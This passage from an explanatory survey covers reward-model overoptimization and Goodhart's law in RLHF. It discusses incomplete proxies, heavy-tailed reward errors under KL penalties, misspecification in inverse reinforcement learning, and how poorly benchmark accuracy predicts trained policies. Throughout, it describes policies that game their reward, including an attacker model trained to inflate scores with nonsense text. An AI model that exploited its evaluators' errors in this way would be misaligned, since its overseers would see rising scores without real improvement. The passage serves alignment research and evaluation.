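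Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, no attribute can fall below 0, and the system raises revenue and engagement together. True utility, the sum of all four attributes, then changes as follows.

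| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, true utility rises, because a small sacrifice of diversity and well-being brings a large increase in revenue and engagement. But each further increase of the same size requires a larger sacrifice, and true utility ends below where it started.

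Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This is harmless if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives a condition under which it is harmful. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a bounded set, so that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, full optimization pushes utility down to that level or below, provided the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so if the sets aren't all bounded, there is some incomplete proxy for which utility doesn't fall this way.

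Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that the extra utility it adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The angle between the rewards can be very small in this case. If an omitted attribute has 1 percent of the weight of the one in the proxy, the two rewards are about 0.6 degrees apart. But if the system can raise the proxy reward slightly by letting the omitted attribute fall by a million, the true reward falls by about 10,000. The STARC bound still holds, but an attribute that can fall this far widens the range of achievable outcomes, which makes the bound's constant very large.

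The theorem's strongest assumption is that the system can always trade an attribute the proxy omits for one it includes. In practice, a recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and the advertising revenue they bring. Optimizing for revenue would then protect users' well-being to some extent, even though the proxy omits it. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the system optimizes it fully.

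Relaxing these last two assumptions gives better results. If the system can keep the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. However, it is hard to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can update the proxy as the world changes, rewarding at each stage the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. In the table, the designers should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop, because no trade between attributes can then increase utility.

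### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Chatbot developers usually limit optimization pressure with a KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if, on the reference policy's answers, the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

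A policy can exploit such errors cheaply. Take the answers with errors above a threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities alone. Each of these answers adds at least t to the score, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(error > t)].

As t increases, the policy gives answers with errors above t more rarely, but each one scores higher. The KL divergence depends on how quickly larger errors become rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, the negative logarithm of the chance of an error above t grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero while the gain in score remains. If that chance falls exponentially, its negative logarithm grows in proportion to t and the KL divergence doesn't vanish.

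The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average error by 10 in this way. The chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for the heavy-tailed errors and e⁻ᵗ for the light-tailed errors.

| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors (nats) | KL divergence, light-tailed errors (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

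Even the most efficient policy needs 7.6 nats of divergence with the light-tailed errors, while 0.0002 nats or even less is enough with the heavy-tailed ones. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly rise at such a small divergence, so the engineer sees a much better score from a policy almost identical to the original, but the answers are hardly any better on average.

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the theorem shows only that such policies exist and that true reward fails to improve under them, not that it collapses. With a penalty of fixed strength, they think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, and true reward may then rise too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. A policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can give up some ordinary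 quality to stay within the limit.

Measuring divergence by visit counts instead of action probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because the problem lies in KL itself. Chi-squared divergence does better. The heavy-tailed errors in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so by the inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' method, any policy that raises the average error by 10 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. Another remedy is to cap the reward, but this can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

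### When the errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They prove a similar result, under a slightly stronger condition on the tails, for a system that picks at random among answers scoring above a rising threshold. With heavy-tailed errors and a much lighter-tailed true reward, the same kind of selection eventually gives answers whose average true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

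Independence between the error and the true reward matters as much as light tails. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, put that limit at 0, while a direct calculation gives 1. In either case, raising the threshold eventually stops improving the true reward.

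El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They show that the tail of the error distribution determines which applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this work to errors that depend on the true reward.

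If the true reward and the error together follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, dependence between them does little harm. Selecting for higher proxy scores keeps raising the true reward, as long as the true reward varies more than the error. With a variance of 2 for the true reward, 1 for the error and no correlation between them, each 3-point increase in proxy score raises the true reward by 2 points on average. A covariance of 0.5 lowers this gain to about 1.9 points, and a covariance of -0.5 raises it to 2.25. The correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected answers still fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, and it is a reason not to judge a proxy only by its correlation on high-scoring answers.

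The outcome is much worse in the heavy-tailed example, where the largest errors fall on the answers with the lowest true reward. Selecting high scores therefore drives the true reward towards its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, though still a heavy one. This faster fall comes from how the example ties errors to true reward, so it isn't a general rule about tails.

### Tests on reward models

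Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They had Starling score 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot and also looked at scores for 30,000 sequences of random text. Starling's scores for the chatbot's answers looked light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, because heavy tails in the error and in the true reward could in principle cancel.

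They also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing that sequence 1 percent of the time would require a divergence of over 13 nats from the chatbot, the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search therefore found no low-divergence exploit of the kind in the theorem, though it could have missed one among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

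These results don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, because answers that exploit the reward model may also have features that people dislike. If so, a light tail does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the effect of heavier tails, they raised a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign, and trained a chatbot on the transformed scores. They used a stronger reward model's scores in place of the true reward. With a KL penalty, the score the stronger model gave the chatbot rose and then collapsed as the chatbot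 moved away from its starting point.

Raising scores to a power keeps the ranking of individual answers but changes the ranking of policies that choose among answers at random. At the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 while a score of 1 stays at 1, so even a small chance of the higher-scoring answer contributes most of a policy's average score. The experiment therefore changes the reward function substantially, even though a test of which answer scores higher would show no difference.

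Zhang and colleagues also tried Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as order 1. Higher orders penalize large increases in probability more heavily, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and levelled off instead of collapsing. They prove that capping a Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 limits how far the proxy score can rise, even for some heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³, and it doesn't show whether true reward improves.

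In another experiment, exploitation produced the heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model with sequences of text fragments that didn't have to make sense. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced the tail and kept the separate model's score from falling. A reward model's scores can thus look light-tailed on ordinary answers but heavy-tailed once a policy has learned to exploit it.

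Zhang and colleagues gave all the penalties the same coefficient, which makes their effects harder to compare. For the same two policies, a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were stronger as well as differently shaped. A larger KL coefficient might have prevented some of the collapses.

Correcting the reward model's overestimates can make the KL penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. After further training made the reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, policies did better without the penalty.

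## What can be measured about a learned reward model

Every guarantee so far depends on a number that relates the proxy to the true reward, such as a distance, an angle or a correlation. Computing that number exactly requires the true reward, and an engineer who could easily evaluate the true reward would optimize it directly. If human graders' verdicts count as the true reward, the engineer can collect samples of it, but only for answers that some policy has already produced.

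The usual workaround is to train a policy on the reward model and have people judge its answers. This is expensive, and it is hard to tell whether bad answers come from the reward model or from the training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also points out that the reward model's training data and the final evaluation both depend on human approval, so an error that fools people during training will probably fool them again during evaluation.

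Some cheaper measurements need neither the true reward nor a training run:

- the distance between two reward functions that the engineer already has;
- accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred;
- agreement with a stand-in judge, usually a larger reward model.

None of these measurements determines the regret after optimization, which is what the engineer wants to know. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1. The model's accuracy is 100 percent, because it ranks every pair correctly. But its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.51 out of 2 with L2 norms, because it scores the middle answer almost as low as the worst one. A policy that gives the best answer 2 percent of the time and the worst answer otherwise has a return of 0.02 under the reward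 model, while a policy that always gives the middle answer has a return of 0.01. Their true returns are 0.02 and 0.5. Full optimization still does no harm in this example, because the best answer has the highest score under both rewards.

### How mistakes about people affect the inferred reward

Even if nobody can measure the distance between a learned reward and the true reward, we might hope to prove that learning makes it small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people act on their preferences, and no such model fits real people exactly. In the Boltzmann-rational model, for example, a person chooses each action with probability proportional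 to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and β sets how consistently the person picks better actions.

Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the behavioural model is slightly wrong. They measure this with the L2 STARC distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. If people are Boltzmann-rational, their behaviour determines the policy ordering and the distance is 0. The distance is still 0 if the assumed value of β is wrong, because that only rescales the inferred reward.

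A slightly wrong discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward. Suppose a person discounts the future at 0.90 per step, but the algorithm assumes 0.91. Potential shaping at the assumed discount doesn't change the behaviour that the algorithm predicts, so the data can't rule out any amount of it. If the shaping gives one state a potential of 10,000, entering that state adds 9,100 to the reward, and leaving it a step later subtracts 10,000. At a discount of 0.91, these cancel. At 0.90, the later loss is discounted to 9,000, so each visit adds a net reward of 100, which may outweigh every real reward. With a potential of −10,000, each visit has a net reward of −100.

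Both inferred rewards fit the data equally well, and as the potentials grow they become almost exact opposites, with a distance near 1. The true reward must therefore be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees or more. Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model that ignores potential shaping, as all the common ones do, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, unless actions have no effect on the next state.

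A matching theorem covers errors in the assumed transition probabilities. For example, a reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails averages zero if the coin is fair, so it has no effect on behaviour, but it averages 20 per toss if heads comes up 51 percent of the time.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Suppose β is 1 and someone values a brief answer 0.01 more than a long one. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts that this person chooses the brief answer 50.25 percent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore raises the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards from 0 to 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy may contain even a slight error.

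These are worst cases, and some are less alarming than they look. The half-point example involves a preference so weak that reversing it makes a difference of only 0.01, although a careless person with a lot at stake could make equally random choices. The shaping example needs enormous potentials, which an algorithm that favours small rewards would be unlikely to infer. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. In their longer article, they cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who confirmed empirically that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward but found that making the model more accurate can reduce those errors.

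The results on discounting and transitions also apply less to chatbots, because engineers usually fit a chatbot's reward model to comparisons between whole answers rather than to behaviour over many steps. Still, theory gives no general reason to expect a small distance, so evidence that a particular reward model is close has to come from experiments.

### Experiments with a stand-in judge

The 2022 study by Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments. They varied the size of their proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and recorded how the score from the large stand-in model changed with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They found that these formulas fitted the change in score:

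- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α determines the initial rise and β determines the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

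The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so one could predict the peak score for an untested size. Larger proxies generally led to higher scores from the large model, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

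Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this when selecting from 1,000 answers. If it were true in general, held-out loss would be a good predictor of how well a proxy holds up under optimization. Later studies give less support to this.

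The study used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted a formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, an effect that Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly.

Their theoretical model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and contains no information about the others. A policy that relies on the data therefore can't gain more, on average, than the best of the compared answers would bring, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The KL divergence separately limits how far the policy can favour good answers. Together, these limits give

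gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the cap on the divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The cap should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A higher cap adds nothing to the possible gain and leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the judge's highest score as they selected from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent, so that experiment can't distinguish between the two curves. For the larger proxies, the √log M curve fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise. If the gain were exactly proportional to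 √log M, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only 40 percent.

The trend also held when random noise reversed a third of the judge's labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Both studies measure regret against the stand-in judge, which is only a proxy for what people want, so they count any error the learned reward model picks up from the judge's labels as correct.

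*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the last. The survey also reports overoptimization in DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent it.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Engineers who choose among existing reward models usually consult a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers of known relative quality. The most widely used one, RewardBench, measures accuracy. Two papers found that such scores predicted the results of training poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between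 accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. But *RM-Bench* (2024) introduced another benchmark and reported that higher scores on it were associated with larger gains from best-of-n selection in code and mathematics.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the disagreement because it tested both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing gets 25 percent. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

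Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n by having each of 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on those tests.

Malik and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The initial chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO if they came from the same base model as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Results were much worse when either condition wasn't met, so some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

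The difference between the two uses makes sense. Choosing the best of 16 answers corresponds to a divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original policy, which still produces all the answers. A test on ordinary answers therefore covers most of what the reward model will have to score. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes and starts to produce answers unlike those in the test. The 0.87 also comes from reward models of very different quality, so it may not help much in choosing between two good ones.

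*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar result for two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict on an answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable scores on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests while its reward kept rising.

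*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable and results were better.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark for how well reward models fit individual users. The paper reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. This suggests that a benchmark designed for a particular use can predict these results better than a general one, but the evidence comes from a single kind of task.

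### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. The paper measures the spread of scores by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

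A test of this idea used a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five proxies were trained on different mixtures of the chatbot's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. A sixth proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly but barely separated their scores. The table shows how strongly several measurements made before training correlated with the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

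| Measurement | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from only six proxies, one of which was designed to be accurate but uninformative, and Razin and colleagues warn against treating them as typical. The results do show that accuracy alone can mislead, and that it matters which answers it is measured on. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's answers but less accurate on the chatbot's own answers trained the chatbot poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

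In the first couple of passes, some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The true reward had a variance of 0.256, while the proxy with the highest variance had 0.630. A STARC distance can't predict this, since the true reward is at distance 0 from itself. Razin and colleagues also found that with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, so the faster start didn't make the proxy safe to optimize hard.

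Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several chatbots with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one chatbot to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every user.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some reward errors even speed up learning. Suppose an excellent answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and a bad answer has −1. If the mediocre answer is much more probable at first, training on the true reward concentrates the policy on it. Progress then stalls, for an arbitrarily long time if the excellent answer is rare enough. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the stall and moves the policy directly to the excellent answer, even though the proxy is far from the true reward, with a STARC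 distance of 0.92.

Shang and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed amount of training, errors on sufficiently improbable answers have little effect. The required probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run can determine the outcome of a longer one. The theorem is therefore consistent with the example in which one overrated answer out of 10,000 ruined the result.

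Based on these results, they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking if every worse answer scores below the policy's average, because training usually doesn't favour such answers. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure generally predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version they tried, and in some settings it was negative.

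The evidence supports using accuracy to reject bad reward models, but not to choose the best one or to decide how hard to optimize it. Malik and colleagues likewise call a good benchmark score necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes the distinction between accuracy on a fixed test and the performance of the trained policy as nothing new.

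### What each check can establish

| Check | What a good result supports | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | The reward model ranks ordinary answers well | An overrated answer too rare to appear in the test |
| Estimated distance from a stand-in | The two reward functions are close on the answers covered | An error that both reward functions share |
| Adversarial search for bad answers with high scores | Exploits are hard to find by this kind of search | An exploit that training reaches but the search does not |
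| Fresh human judgement of the trained policy | The policy does well on the prompts tested | An answer that also fools the graders |

Held-out accuracy is the easiest check to run, and it is most useful when the policy stays close to the one that produced the test answers. Engineers can improve the check by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, but they have to keep collecting them as the policy changes.

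Unlike accuracy, an estimated distance can support a regret bound. It can do so only for regret measured by the stand-in, and only if the engineer knows the bound's constant. Sampling noise can also make the estimate useless as a bound, as it did in the Reacher experiment.

A successful adversarial search proves that the reward model has an error, although training might never find it. A failed search, like the one by Kwa and colleagues, is much weaker evidence that the model has no errors, because it covers only a tiny part of the possible text. An engineer can make the search more informative by using at least as much computation as the planned training and by searching for answers the policy could learn to produce.

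Of these checks, only grading the trained policy's answers directly measures the result of optimization. If graders find nothing wrong with 300 randomly chosen answers, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that they would object to no more than 1 percent of the policy's answers to similar prompts. This bound no longer applies if training continues or the prompts change, and a 1 percent failure rate may be far too high if a single failure would be disastrous. Graders also miss falsehoods that they believe, and more grading of the same kind doesn't fix this. The engineer needs other evidence, such as the result of running the code or checking the claim against a reliable record.
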